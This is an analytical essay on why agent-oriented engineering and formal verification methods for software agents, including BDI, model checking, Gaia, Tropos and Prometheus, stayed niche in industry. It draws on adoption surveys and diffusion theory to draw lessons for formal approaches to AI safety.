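# Why formal agent engineering methods stayed niche, and what that predicts for formal AI safety

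## Agents, formal methods and what counts as adoption

In computer science, an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions to reach goals. From the 1990s on, researchers built an engineering discipline around such programs, with design methods, programming languages, message standards and tools for proving that an agent behaves as its makers intended. Industry used few of them. Formal methods are an older and broader group of techniques that describe a system mathematically and prove properties of that description. Some industries did adopt these. Some researchers now hope to use proofs to make advanced AI safe. One example is guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. The history of agent engineering is relevant to those hopes, but how relevant depends on what a proof covers and what counts as using a method.

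### A robot with two goals

The word "agent" has never had a settled meaning, as Jennings and Wooldridge, computer scientists who helped to shape the field, acknowledged. They defined an agent as a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act there on its own to meet its design objectives, and they expected most colleagues to accept this definition. Wooldridge and Ciancarini, in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*, break it into four properties. An agent runs without direct human intervention (autonomy), responds in time to changes around it (reactivity), takes the initiative towards goals (pro-activeness) and deals with other agents or people (social ability).

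Under a loose definition, many kinds of software count as agents. *A survey of Agent-Oriented Software Engineering* (Tveit, 2001) included the animated paperclip in Microsoft Office, computer viruses and Google's web crawler. By that definition, agents were already everywhere in 2001, so their spread is weak evidence of how widely people adopted methods for engineering them. The same caution applies to today's agents built on large language models.

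A hospital delivery robot might have two goals, to bring each parcel to the right ward and never to run out of battery on the way. Wooldridge and Ciancarini single out an assumption behind conventional procedures, that the conditions at the start still hold while the procedure runs. If the robot is following the procedure "drive to ward 12" and someone shuts a fire door halfway through, the procedure fails. A robot that recalculates its whole plan at every metre avoids that problem, but may spend so long calculating that the parcel arrives late.

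The belief-desire-intention model, or BDI, is a way of organising a program to handle this. The robot's beliefs are its stored information about position, battery and doors, some of which may be wrong. Its desires are its objectives, which can conflict. At 12% charge, for example, it can't both deliver now and recharge now. Its intentions are the plan it has currently settled on. The names come from psychology, but all three are ordinary data. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, note that beliefs can be stored as a variable or a database.

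Rao and Georgeff's argument for storing intentions separately starts from the fire-door problem. Their own example was air traffic control, where the wind can change while the computer is still working out a landing sequence. Reconsidering at every step takes too much time, but a program that never reconsiders will carry out plans that no longer work. A stored plan lets the program carry on until something significant changes, and the designer can decide what counts as significant. A "blindly committed" robot ignores any information that conflicts with its plan and drives up to the shut door. A "single-minded" robot drops the plan when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also drops it when its goals change, for example because the ward cancels the order.

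If a second robot, from another manufacturer, uses the same charging point, the two form a multi-agent system, in which several agents cooperate, compete or negotiate. In object-oriented programming, the dominant style of the 1990s, one piece of code can run another's public operations at any time. An agent can only send another agent a request, and the receiving program determines whether to act on it.

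### What a proof covers

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Reading □ as "at every moment" and ◇ as "now or at some later moment", the robot's two goals become:

□ (battery > 0)

□ (parcel accepted → ◇ parcel delivered)

The upper line is a safety property: nothing bad ever happens. The lower one is a liveness property: something good eventually does.

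Model checking is an automatic search through all reachable states of a model for a violation of the specification. In Wooldridge and Ciancarini's description, an engineer or a tool first turns the program into a model that contains every computation the program could perform. An algorithm then tests whether the specification, written as a logical formula, holds in that model. For CTL, a widely used temporal logic, the time this test takes grows only in proportion to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states.

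State explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as components are added, limits how large a system anyone can check exhaustively. If the model of the robot has 20 locations, 10 battery levels and 3 parcel conditions, it has up to 600 states. Two such robots have up to 360,000 joint states, and four have up to about 130 billion.

For the single robot, a model checker would probably report that the liveness property fails. It would print a counterexample in which the ward door shuts each time the robot approaches, the robot goes back to recharge, and this repeats forever. The engineer would then add an assumption, such as that the door eventually stays open long enough for the robot to pass, and run the check again.

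In deductive verification, the engineer does not search but derives a logical theory from the program's text and proves that the specification follows from it. One such proof can cover any number of robots, but finding it is hard, and Wooldridge and Ciancarini point out that operators for time and belief make it considerably harder. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote it.

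Either way, the result has three parts: a model, a property and a list of assumptions. The guarantee holds for the real robot only as far as all three match reality. If the model treats the battery gauge's reading as the actual charge, and the gauge reads 15% when the battery is nearly empty, the robot stops in the corridor even though the theorem is still true. The property can also be wrong. If the engineer defined "delivered" as "the robot is at the ward and its tray is empty", a parcel that fell off in the lift counts as delivered. This difference between what was proved and what people wanted to be true is called the specification gap.

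For BDI agents, Wooldridge and Ciancarini also saw no clear way to work out an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions from a program written in an ordinary programming language. There was an efficient model-checking algorithm for BDI logic, but nobody knew in general how to obtain the model to check.

### Design methods and proof tools

Much of agent engineering involved no proof. An agent-oriented methodology is a set of steps, notations and guidelines for designing software as agents, and Wooldridge and Ciancarini call the methodologies of their day "structured but non-mathematical". An analyst who uses Gaia, one of the best known, lists the roles in a system and gives each role its responsibilities, permissions and protocols. Gaia sorts the responsibilities into safety and liveness properties, but the result is a design, and no step of the method establishes that the finished program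 follows it. Such methods can fairly be called "semi-formal", whereas model checkers and proof assistants produce a theorem or a counterexample.

Even if informal agent methods failed to spread, it does not necessarily follow that proof, the harder tool, had no chance. Wooldridge and Ciancarini did expect that agent techniques would need informal, structured methods to spread beyond universities, because most working software engineers use methods of that kind.

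The argument works only for obstacles that agent design methods share with tools that prove properties of agents. Both ask programmers to think in terms of goals and beliefs, and both depended largely on research groups for software and training, so a failure for either reason counts against both. But a design method competes with other design methods. A team that found ordinary object-oriented diagrams good enough had no reason to learn Gaia, and its choice doesn't show how much it would have valued a guarantee that diagrams cannot give. The record of tools that prove properties of agents is more direct evidence about formal AI safety, but there is less of it.

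### When a method counts as adopted

Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread is discussed below, defined adoption as "full use of an innovation as the best course of action available" (as quoted by the reference publisher EBSCO). Software firms usually adopt a technology in stages. *Technology Diffusion* (McKean, Shorter and colleagues, 2007) simulated the spread of agent technology and gave each firm five possible stages: not yet considered, under consideration, on trial, partially adopted and fully adopted. Counting trials as adoption will give a much higher figure than leaving them out.

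Technology readiness levels help to define adoption. *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), sets out the usual scale. Level 1 is preliminary research on a basic concept, laboratory demonstrations come at around level 4, and at level 9 the technology works in a finished product in its intended environment. For software, the NASA version in the National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) also requires complete documentation and a standing team for maintenance. In *Comparison of Multi-Agent Platform Usability for Industrial-Grade Applications*, Wrona, Ganzha and colleagues (2024) put typical research software at levels 4 to 5 and say that businesses need levels 8 to 9. Many researchers have no reason to go further, because they can publish without doing so.

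A method with high readiness is still not adopted if only its inventors use it. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, asks whether anyone outside the group that developed a new technique uses it. Her question and the readiness scale together give a workable definition: a method is adopted when people outside the group that developed it use it in operation, at level 8 or 9.

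The definition excludes some impressive-looking cases. OASIS, an air traffic system for Sydney airport, was a showpiece of BDI technology. Rao and Georgeff reported in 1995 that it was being tested there, and some years later Wooldridge and Ciancarini still described it as in field trials. Wooldridge and Ciancarini trace the BDI architecture behind it, the Procedural Reasoning System, to the Stanford Research Institute rather than Australia. But Rao and Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, present BDI theory, earlier BDI systems and applications such as OASIS as their own work. On that evidence OASIS fails on both counts, since it was still in trials and came from BDI's own developers. Corporate sponsorship does not count as adoption either. Telecom Italia and British Telecommunications both paid for agent platforms, the software on which agents run and exchange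 messages, yet McKean and colleagues found that telecommunications companies only rarely put agents on their main networks, because of the risk.

Any claim about how widely a method has spread also needs to specify the group of potential users. Pfleeger would count only the developers whom a technique suits, since a language for writing compilers has not failed just because web designers do not use it. By this measure, a method can be niche and still have reached nearly everyone who needs it.

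Developers can adopt a method's ideas without adopting the method. Wrona and colleagues suggest that developers may be building agent-like systems unknowingly, with mainstream tools and under other names. They also describe Whitestein, a software company that first advertised its logistics products as agent-based and later played this down. This is a respectable outcome for a design idea, because loosely coupled components are useful whatever people call them. Formal proof loses more when it is only partly adopted. A team that adopts the habit of writing down safety properties, but only tests them, has probably improved its software without gaining a guarantee that those properties hold.

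### Six questions to ask of a method

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the communication scholar Everett Rogers named five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads. Complexity slows adoption and the other four speed it up, according to El Malouf and Bahemia's summary, also titled *Diffusion of Innovations* (2023). Bloomfield, Craigen and colleagues drew on Rogers for formal methods in *Formal Methods Diffusion* (2000), and McKean and colleagues later applied diffusion theory to agents. The table adds outside compulsion, which Rogers treats as a type of decision, not as an attribute of the innovation.

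| Factor | General question | For the robot's maker, offered a model checker |
|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | Is it better than what people use now? | Does it find faults that a month of test drives misses? |
| Compatibility | Does it fit existing tools, skills and habits? | Does it accept the code the programmers already write? |
| Complexity | How hard is it to understand and use? | Can someone without training in logic state the property? |
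| Trialability | Can people try it on a small scale? | Can the firm check the charging routine alone? |
| Observability | Can others see the results? | Can a hospital tell a verified robot from a tested one? |
| Compulsion | Does a law, or the threat of liability, force its use? | Will a regulator keep an unverified robot off the wards? |

The five attributes concern what potential users perceive, which may differ from what researchers can demonstrate. Pfleeger cites a study by Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley of about 90 researchers and practitioners. The practitioners gave most weight to case studies, field studies and replicated experiments, while the researchers preferred theoretical proof, static analysis (inspecting code without running it) and simulation. Formal methods may be at a disadvantage here, because the evidence that their inventors find most natural is the kind that buyers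 discount. Observability is a problem for any safety technique, because users cannot see the accidents it prevents.

Compulsion should be listed separately because it can override the other factors. Pfleeger describes how the US Department of Defense imposed the Ada programming language on its suppliers, and how the British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of their benefits. Liability works less directly, by making a failure expensive enough that a firm looks for a defence in advance. A powerful customer can have a similar effect. McKean and colleagues mention General Electric, which made most of its suppliers, including law firms, bid for its business in online auctions. Where such pressure exists, adoption is weak evidence that users liked the method.

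El Malouf and Bahemia note that Rogers's theory, and so the checklist, has no specific variables for standards, critical mass or sunk costs. These may matter more for a message standard than anything in the table, because a language for talking to other agents has little value until other agents use it. Such effects belong under relative advantage, as long as that advantage is understood to depend on how many others have already adopted the standard.

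### How far the record can predict

History supports only modest forecasts. There are few cases, and six yes-or-no questions allow 64 patterns of answers, far more than there are well-documented methods, so almost any outcome can be explained after the fact. Selection bias adds to the problem, since people study agent engineering for lessons partly because it failed. Features common to the failures may be just as common among methods that succeeded. Comparing the failures with formal methods that industry adopted helps, although those cases were also chosen in hindsight.

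Adoption also does not show how good a method is. El Malouf and Bahemia describe a "pro-innovation bias" in diffusion research, the assumption that everyone should adopt an innovation quickly. Pfleeger recalls firms that bought design tools which soon vanished from the market. Some of the developers who ignored agent methods may have judged correctly that they did not need them.

Conditions also change, and the agent community's own forecast shows how much that can matter. Pfleeger reports a study by Redwine and Riddle, which found that software technologies from the 1960s and 1970s, including formal verification, took 11 to 23 years to mature enough to be popularised, and 17 on average. In 2005 AgentLink, a European network for agent research, similarly used the history of object-oriented programming to estimate that agents would need at least 20 years to reach industrial maturity. Nineteen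 years later, Wrona and colleagues found little change in industrial acceptance. The 20 years had not quite passed, but a technology about to become standard practice should have been visibly spreading by then.

McKean and colleagues had already given reasons in 2007 to doubt the comparison with object-oriented programming, which arrived when there were fewer programmers, less installed software and fewer entrenched standards to displace. Proponents of agents had to persuade an industry that already had working tools. Conditions could become more favorable for formal AI safety, though some of the old obstacles are more likely to ease than others. The shortage of people who can write proofs makes proofs expensive, and they could become cheaper, but cheaper proofs would not close the gap between a battery gauge's reading and the battery's actual charge.

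## What surveys of deployed agent systems found

Most of the evidence on how widely agent methods were used comes from a few surveys run by agent researchers and answered mostly by other agent researchers. Developers who had never heard of the methods, or had tried them and given up, had little reason to take part, so the figures, though low, probably still overstate use.

### The AgentLink forecast

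AgentLink's 2005 roadmap for the field made a more specific and more hopeful projection than the "at least 20 years" to industrial maturity in Wrona and colleagues' summary of it. *Agent Technology* (Luck, McBurney and colleagues, 2005) assumed that 75% of organisations developing software would eventually use object-oriented programming and that 35% would use agents. It gave agents the same growth rate as objects, but with a start in 1985 instead of 1962. On these assumptions, 12% of organisations would use agents by 2010, and adoption would grow fastest in mid-2014.

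Luck and colleagues assumed both ceilings and estimated the growth rate from landmarks in the history of object-oriented programming, so none of these figures came from market data. They made the forecast conditional on better tools, methodologies and standards. AgentLink also polled 23 experts, 18 of them from industry, though seven of those 18 worked for small firms specialising in agents. On average the panel expected mainstream deployment in 2010, which the roadmap called optimistic for anything beyond limited applications. The roadmap also said that, outside a few niches, only researchers used BDI programming languages.

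### Nine showcase systems

AgentLink also collected case studies to win over cautious buyers. *Crossing the Agent Technology Chasm* (Munroe, Miller and colleagues, 2006) describes nine systems. The "chasm" is a marketing term for the gap between enthusiasts, who try a new technology because they share the vision, and the pragmatic majority, who first want to see costs and benefits. Some reported benefits were large. According to Luck and colleagues, Acklin's system let insurers identify the client and claim in a cross-border motor accident in two minutes instead of six months. A simulation by Eurobios allowed a maker of cardboard boxes to reduce its warehouse stocks by more than 35%.

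About eight years later two agent researchers, Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer, tried to find out what had become of eight of the nine.

| Supplier | Purpose of the system | State about eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Oriented Software (AOS) | Simulating soldiers' behaviour for the UK Ministry of Defence | In use |
| Whitestein | Planning road freight | In use |
| Magenta | Assigning cargoes to oil tankers | In use |
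| Almende | Managing communications | In use |
| Eurobios | Simulating a box factory | Once in use, since abandoned |
| Rockwell Automation | Controlling chilled water on US Navy ships | Prototype, never commercialised |
| Combined Systems | Managing crises | Research project, not taken up |
| Acklin | Exchanging insurance claims | Unknown |
| NuTech | Planning production and distribution for an energy company | Not followed up |

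Müller and Fischer considered it good news that four of the eight systems had survived, because three or four of every ten venture-backed start-ups fail completely and only two produce substantial returns. That comparison is too favorable, because a system can stay in operation without earning substantial returns and AgentLink had chosen these cases to advertise the technology. The Eurobios simulation fell out of use despite the savings, so a measurable benefit did not guarantee that a system would stay in use.

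The case studies are also weak evidence that agent methods had spread to other developers. Wrona and colleagues list six of the nine and note that all six ran on proprietary agent software. Customers outside the supplying firms used the finished products, but specialists had built them.

### Researchers as users

In May 2008, *Survey on the current practice of MAS application and deployment* (Dignum, 2008) asked subscribers to a mailing list for agent researchers about the tools and methodologies behind their real projects. Only 25 people answered, 21 from universities and two from industry. *Designing agent systems* (Dignum and Dignum, 2010) concluded that few agent systems were built for industry. The poor response to the survey may point to a shortage of applications, although a mostly academic mailing list was a bad place to look for them.

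The same survey's respondents made little use of their own field's tools. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (Winikoff, 2012) reports from the survey's data that ten of the 25 projects used no agent platform and 14 used no agent-oriented methodology. No methodology had more than two identified users, and perhaps only two projects ran on a platform designed for agents with beliefs and goals. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, finding 40% without a platform would be compatible with a true figure from about 23% to 59%.

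Winikoff, a researcher in agent engineering, then looked for signs of industry involvement at AAMAS, the field's main conference. Companies made up seven of its 14 sponsors in 2007 and none of its 14 in 2012, though he warned that the financial crisis could explain much of this drop. Of the 655 people registered for the 2012 conference, he found 14 with a company e-mail address, about 2%. This is an underestimate, because he searched for addresses containing ".com" or ".co" and companies in some countries, such as France, use other endings.

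Industry's involvement was more mixed in the conference papers. In 2010, eight of the ten full papers in the industry track had authors from industry. By 2012 the organisers had replaced that track with one for "innovative applications", where only one of the seven full papers had an author from outside academia, who worked for the US Coast Guard. The change of track may explain some of the fall.

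His evidence on tools is harder to dismiss. None of the seven full application papers of 2012 used an agent programming language or an agent-oriented methodology. In 2010 he found no sign of the languages and little of the methodologies. These were agent researchers presenting to other agent researchers, so they must have known about the tools. Winikoff argued that the applications did not need them. One paper, for example, used game theory to schedule coast guard patrols, a coordination problem in which an agent's goals and plans hardly matter. He recommended that his colleagues stop designing new languages and methodologies and work instead on interaction between agents and on assurance, meaning grounds for confidence that a system will not misbehave.

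### The survey of 152 applications

Müller and Fischer began the largest count of agent systems in 2012. They received 103 nominations through an open call on the main agent mailing lists from July to early October, and found another 99 candidates by searching AAMAS application papers from 2005 to 2012. They then removed duplicates, work finished before 2000, and papers without an application, which left 152 systems from 21 countries.

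The survey's method favoured inclusion. *Online Survey on Application Impact of Multiagent Systems and Technologies* (2012), the call for nominations, encouraged people to list their own work, even if unpublished. A system qualified if it used results of agent research at its core, whether or not anyone called it an agent system. Academics nominated 61% of the applications.

The organisers sorted the systems by technology readiness level, placing 46 at levels 8 to 9, 55 at levels 5 to 7 (pilots with live industrial data) and 46 at levels 1 to 4. The remaining five were not strictly applications and included benchmarks and work on standards. The top group covers systems in operation at any time since 2000, including those no longer running, though it is often quoted as 31% "deployed". Developers or owners confirmed the status of about 35 of these systems (76%). For the others, the organisers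 relied on papers, websites and personal contacts.

Companies and public bodies working alone accounted for 26 of the 46, universities working alone for four, and partnerships between the two for the other 16. Logistics, manufacturing and telecommunications had the most mature systems. Müller and Fischer concluded that agents did best in "niche markets".

Wrona and colleagues misinterpret two figures from this survey. The organisers sent a fact sheet to a contact person for each of the 152 applications and got 89 back. Wrona and colleagues give 89 as the number of applications "confirmed as active" and infer that many of the rest were no longer maintained. But some of the returned fact sheets were for research prototypes that had never been deployed, and a missing fact sheet shows only that nobody replied. The survey did not count how many systems were still running, except among the AgentLink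 cases. Wrona and colleagues also say that academics initiated 61% of the applications, but 61% is the share that academics nominated for the survey.

The fact sheets are the best available evidence on whether deployed systems used agent tools. Of the 75 systems whose fact sheets covered this, 51 used an agent platform. The share was 80% among the 30 mature systems and 60% among the 45 less mature ones. Müller and Fischer suggested that platforms might contribute to business success, but the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. They also offered an explanation that fits the record better, which is that Telecom Italia, Telefónica, AOS and Whitestein supplied many of the mature systems and built them on their own platforms. This report does not count a company's use of its own invention as adoption.

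The survey covered platforms and programming languages but reported nothing about verification. We can't tell from a system's use of a platform whether anyone proved a property of that system, so the count provides little direct evidence about the demand for proof.

### Opinion and evidence since 2015

*A Survey on Factors That Impact Industrial Agent Acceptance* (Leitão and Karnouskos, 2015) asked for opinions instead of applications. It collected 118 answers through a technical committee on industrial agents, related conferences and agent mailing lists. Half the respondents worked at universities and a third in companies, and about 80% had at least four years' experience with agents.

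Of this sympathetic group, 68% considered industrial agents mature enough for productive use, yet about 70% also agreed that their usefulness still had to be proved in practice. Engineers and developers were the least convinced, with 55% considering agents ready for production, compared with 72% of managers. Of all respondents, 59% thought agent concepts could be implemented with other technologies. Companies with no connection to agents were largely missing, though their reasons for not using them would have been the most informative.

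By 2024 Wrona and colleagues judged that industrial interest in agent engineering had declined. They based this on the literature and named examples, not on a new count. Their recent examples include three projects by the German company Actoron: a control system for a waste incineration plant (2017), a scheduling system for Huawei (2019) and a BDI-based assistant for the insurer Allstate. Actoron is also the main developer of Jadex, the platform behind its commercial work. They also list Barclays and Walmart, but those companies use agents for simulation, where the agents represent parts of a system under study and don't run anything.

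Wrona and colleagues also asked 30 developers at five large IT companies what matters most when they choose an open-source framework. About 86% put the state of maintenance among their top three criteria. The sample is small, but the result suggests that developers may avoid research groups' software for the ordinary reason that the groups may stop updating it.

The newest figures are for agents built on large language models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners in 26 domains between April and November 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Of the survey responses, 86 were about systems in production or on trial. Because the study sought out people who were already building agents, it cannot show what share of companies use them. The Decoder reports in *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* that the typical corporate agent follows a fixed sequence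 of steps with some freedom within each, and that developers rank robustness, reliability and scalability as their biggest challenge. Winikoff named assurance as an obstacle to adoption in 2012, so the problem has persisted even though the technology has changed.

### Is adoption only late?

On a charitable reading of these figures, agents are developing slowly, as object-oriented programming did. Luck and colleagues date the first object-oriented language, Simula, to 1962, C++ to 1983 and the public release of Java to 1995. They put the start of agents 23 years after the start of objects, so on the same schedule agents should have had an equivalent of C++ by 2006 and of Java by 2018.

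In 2012 it was still reasonable to expect more deployments later, since the survey had found 55 pilots and Müller and Fischer expected some of them to mature. But the roadmap had projected that 12% of software-developing organisations would be using agents by 2010, which would mean many thousands of adopters worldwide. The survey's open call, with its generous rules, found 46 operational systems. It certainly missed some, especially in defence, where secrecy is common, but the undercount would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

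The curve was also wrong about the direction of change. It placed the fastest growth in 2014, but Wrona and colleagues describe a decline after that, with even the agent conferences paying less attention to engineering. A later revival is still possible, but the history of object-oriented programming no longer gives a reason to expect one.

### Is use hidden?

The other charitable reading is that companies use agents but call them something else. Luck and colleagues expected this in 2005, and one of their experts predicted that successful products would not appear to contain agents. Whitestein, as described earlier, dropped the label. Müller and Fischer thought that IBM, Daimler, NASA and Google were presenting agent-like work under other names.

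The two most impressive nominations show how hard such claims are to settle. Several researchers proposed Google's AdWords, where software bids for advertising space on each advertiser's behalf, but nobody responsible for it at Google answered the organisers' questions. The other was a scheduling assistant from CALO, a US military research project led by the institute SRI. Some of CALO's results became the basis of Apple's Siri. A senior scientist at SRI replied that parts of CALO had reached government systems and start-ups, but that none of the deployed components was a multi-agent system. A survey can't resolve a dispute with a system's builders over what counts as a multi-agent system, because they disagree about the term's meaning.

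Hidden use is therefore real, but it mostly involves ideas rather than agent languages or methodologies. Researchers at AAMAS had no reason to conceal their use of these languages and methodologies, and they hardly used them either. The pattern is old. *Applications of Multi-Agent Systems*, an early workshop report, observed that most working systems relied on the simpler techniques in the literature. *Industrial deployment of multi-agent technologies*, a later review, found that industry had still not adopted all the available concepts and techniques.

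Hidden use of this kind does little for tools that verify BDI programs because, as noted earlier, code in an ordinary language does not make an agent's beliefs, goals and plans explicit.

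## The Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus design methodologies

Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus are three of the best-known agent-oriented methodologies. All three are semi-formal: a developer uses diagrams and structured forms to turn a customer's requirements into a design for a set of agents. Their designers wanted working developers to use them, but the surveys showed that even agent researchers rarely did.

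### The case for agents, and some early warnings

In 2001, one of Gaia's designers argued for designing large software systems as sets of agents because nobody can fully predict when or why the parts of such systems will interact. It is therefore better to give each part its own goals and let it decide, while the system is running, when to ask for help and how to answer requests. The example was booking a videoconference. The participants' agents agree on a time, one of them bargains with service providers over price and quality, and the winning provider then bargains with network operators. One agent per party is a natural design because each party has its own interests.

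This argument came with admissions that nobody had figures showing that agents improved software development, and that programmers could reproduce whatever an agent system did in other programming styles. The claimed benefit was that agents gave engineers a better way to think about certain problems. That may be true, but a firm could confirm it only by comparing projects, and hardly any comparisons existed.

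Two of Gaia's three designers, Wooldridge and Jennings, had already warned against overselling agents in *Software Engineering with Agents: Pitfalls and Pratfalls* (1999). They called the evidence for agents "purely anecdotal" and thought developers could probably have built many agent systems just as easily without agents. They described managers who started agent projects with no clear idea of the benefits, and teams so absorbed in experiments that they forgot about requirements, design and testing. Almost every multi-agent project they had come across had spent significant resources writing its own basic infrastructure, such as message handling.

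Some of their advice was hard to reconcile with Gaia, which they presented in the same month. In the Gaia paper, they dismissed existing methods, such as object-oriented design, as unsuitable for agents. In the article on pitfalls, they told developers who had no agent methods to adapt object-oriented ones, which they said could work "to great effect".

### Gaia: roles and interactions

*A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design*, by Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, treats a software system as an organisation in which agents fill roles, much as people fill posts in a company. They named the method Gaia in a later version, *The Gaia Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (2000).

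The analyst first lists the roles, then records each role's protocols, which are its patterns of interaction with other roles. The analyst uses these to fill in a form with the role's permissions and responsibilities, and repeats the steps until the roles and protocols fit together. In the design stage, the developer groups roles into agent types, decides how many agents of each type will run, lists the services each will perform and maps which types send messages to which. The map helps to reveal bottlenecks.

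Gaia's own running example is CoffeeFiller, a role that keeps an office coffee machine full and tells the workers when fresh coffee is ready. An agent in this role may read the machine's name and whether it is full or empty, and may change a number called coffeeStock. It has these two responsibilities:

CoffeeFiller = (Fill . InformWorkers . CheckStock . AwaitEmpty)^ω

coffeeStock > 0

The upper line is the liveness expression. A dot means "followed by", and ω means the sequence in brackets repeats forever. The agent fills the machine, informs the workers, checks the stock, waits until the machine is empty, and starts again. The lower line is the safety condition.

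The notation fixes the order of these activities and the information each one needs. The form for the Fill protocol, for example, names CoffeeFiller as the role that starts it and the coffee machine as the other party. It describes the work only as "Fill coffee machine". The programmer must decide how to do this, how long to wait and what to do if the machine is broken. Wooldridge and colleagues deliberately left these decisions out so that developers could use any programming language.

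The coffee example also has a flaw that none of Gaia's steps would expose. If there are ten portions of coffee and each filling uses one, the tenth filling brings coffeeStock to 0 and breaks the safety condition. Nothing in the role replenishes the stock, and CheckStock only compares the level with a threshold. A careful reader might notice the problem, but a model checker would find it automatically once someone had written down how much coffee each filling uses.

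Gaia's formulas also look more exact than they are. In a larger case study, about how British Telecom quotes prices for network installations, one role vets the customer and collects the customer's requirements in parallel. Gaia writes this with the sign ‖, but Miller and McBurney, in *A Formal Semantics for Gaia Liveness Rules and Expressions*, pointed out that the sign had no formal definition. They gave four possible readings of "a.b.c ‖ d.e.f":

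- One sequence finishes before the other starts.
- The sequences advance in step, a pair of actions at a time.
- The paired actions happen at the same instant.
- The six actions happen in any order that keeps a before b before c, and d before e before f.

Miller and McBurney chose the last reading, which allows 20 orders, while the first allows only two. Two programmers could therefore follow the same design faithfully and write agents that do not work together.

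Miller and McBurney worked on a European health-advice project whose partners had picked Gaia because it was easy to learn and several key people already knew it. Gaia worked well for analysis, but later in development they needed something more formal. Other researchers addressed other limitations of Gaia. Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge (2003), in *Developing multiagent systems*, extended it to open systems, in which agents may not share the same goals. *Experiencing AUML in the Gaia Methodology* proposed a richer notation for protocols, whose meaning Gaia gives in ordinary prose. *The Gaia2JADE Process for Multi-Agent Systems Development* added a way to turn Gaia designs into code for JADE, an agent platform.

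### Tropos: from stakeholders to code

A developer using Tropos starts earlier, with the people and organisations that have an interest in the system. Bresciani, Perini and colleagues, in *Tropos*, took this idea from i*, a modelling language in which actors depend on one another to reach their goals. Their example is a simplified version of a real website that provides cultural information for the Italian province of Trentino. The work has five phases:

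1. **Early requirements.** The analyst draws the interested parties before any software enters the picture. Citizens want cultural information, museums want to provide cultural services and the provincial government wants more people to use the internet. Citizens also depend on the government for "taxes well spent". This is a softgoal, a goal with no clear test of success.
2. **Late requirements.** The planned system joins the diagram as another actor and takes over some of the government's goals. Providing online cultural services, for instance, breaks down into information, reservations, educational services and virtual visits.
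3. **Architectural design.** The designer divides the system into smaller actors, lists the capabilities that each one needs and assigns these to types of agent. In the part of the website that handles searches, 28 capabilities go to eight types of agent.
4. **Detailed design.** Further diagrams set out each agent's plans and messages.
5. **Implementation.** The programmer translates the design into JACK, a BDI programming language with direct counterparts for the design's plans, events and beliefs.

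The main benefit is that a developer can trace each part of the design back to a reason. If the government later drops the goal of increasing internet use, the diagrams show which parts of the system served it.

Much still depends on judgement. Bresciani and colleagues acknowledge that there is more than one way to assign capabilities to agents and that the designer must choose. In their sample code, a plan compares search results with a stored model by calling a single function, which the programmer has to write. No diagram determines when taxes count as well spent, so the specification gap for that goal exists from the start. An extension called Formal Tropos lets developers write requirements in temporal logic, but Miller and McBurney considered it much heavier than Gaia's notation.

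### Prometheus: from goals to plans

*Prometheus* describes a method intended for students and industry programmers with no background in agents. Padgham and Winikoff developed it with Agent Oriented Software, the company behind JACK, and use an online bookshop as their example.

The developer lists what the system can sense, such as a customer placing an order, and what it can do, such as sending an e-mail. The developer also describes the system's "functionalities", which are narrow tasks such as greeting customers by name when they log in. In later versions of Prometheus, the developer identifies the system's goals in this phase too.

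Next, the developer groups functionalities into agents. Functionalities that use the same data probably belong together, and an agent should have a simple name without an "and" in it. In the bookshop, five functionalities become a "shop assistant" agent, and the system creates one for each customer who visits the site. The developer then works out how agents communicate. An example of a sale might show only a bank approving a credit card, but the protocol must also cover a rejection. In the last phase, the developer divides each agent into capabilities, and these into data, events and the plans that the events trigger.

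Prometheus therefore fixes more of an agent's internal structure than Gaia does. Padgham and Winikoff accepted that this made it less useful for agents not built around plans, and thought the loss worthwhile. Software can also check Prometheus's forms against each other. For example, if two functionalities exchange information and belong to different agents, the design must include a link between those agents. But these checks only compare one document with another, so a consistent design can still specify the wrong behaviour, such as a shop assistant that recommends the wrong books.

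Khallouf and Winikoff (2009) observed in *The goal-oriented design of agent systems* that some methodologies used goals to set requirements and targeted platforms on which agents pursue goals, but none had a goal-oriented design process to connect the two. They refined Prometheus to provide one.

### Coverage of the software lifecycle

Commercial software needs testing, installing and maintaining after it is designed. *Understanding Agent-Oriented Software Engineering methodologies* (Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández, 2015) examined how far eight established methodologies and five newer ones covered these stages. The table gives the results for Gaia, Tropos and Prometheus, with totals for the established group.

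| Stage | Gaia | Tropos | Prometheus | Established methodologies that cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (is the project viable?) | No | No | Yes | 3 of 8 |
| Requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Design | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Implementation | No | Yes | Yes | 7 of 8 |
| Testing | No | Yes | Yes | 4 of 8 |
| Installation | No | No | No | 2 of 8 |
| Maintenance | No | No | No | 1 of 8 |

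The standard was generous, since a methodology counted as covering a stage if it covered a single task in that stage. Tropos counted as covering implementation even though developers using it had to write all the code by hand. A tool for Prometheus could turn a design into an outline of a JACK program, but it could not update the design when the code later changed, so the two would no longer match. Gaia's designers published it without supporting tools.

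INGENIAS was the only methodology that covered maintenance, but that result needs some caution because Gómez-Sanz helped to develop it. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández concluded that no agent methodology was complete, mature or highly effective, a criticism that is more credible because it comes from insiders. Winikoff, one of the creators of Prometheus, had written in 2012 that the field had good, usable methodologies and mature tools. Both views may be right if Winikoff was thinking mainly of design, because a method can work well for design and still leave a company unable to estimate maintenance costs.

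Scale was another weakness. Gómez-Sanz and Fuentes-Fernández noted that industrial projects often employ tens or hundreds of people full time, while most case studies of agent methodologies involved a few people for some months.

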